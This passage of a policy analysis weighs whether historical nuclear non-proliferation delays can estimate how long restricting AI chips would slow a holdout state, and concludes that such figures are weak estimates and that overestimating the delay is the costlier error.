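Opponents of using the figures can reply that a range from zero to fourteen years fits almost any plan. Officials would tend to pick the number that suited them, and its historical origin would make it look better supported than it is. The record also mixes different milestones and different meanings of denial, and the six differences between bombs and chips add errors of unknown size.

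A more specific objection is that the delay has a ceiling. In the example with threefold algorithmic progress, even a perfect refusal delays the holdout by just 2.5 years. A nuclear figure of five or ten years could apply only if the gap were much larger, the holdout's chips failed quickly or its research slowed down. A planner would need evidence about AI to establish one of these, and could then calculate the delay without the nuclear figure.

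The case against using historical figures as estimates is therefore stronger than the case for it, though the figures are still useful for challenging a claim that denial is sure to work. Overestimating the delay is also worse than underestimating it. If a coalition expects a five-year delay and gets three, the holdout may reach the limit two years before the coalition is ready, whereas if it expects three and gets five, it has only prepared its second plan too early.
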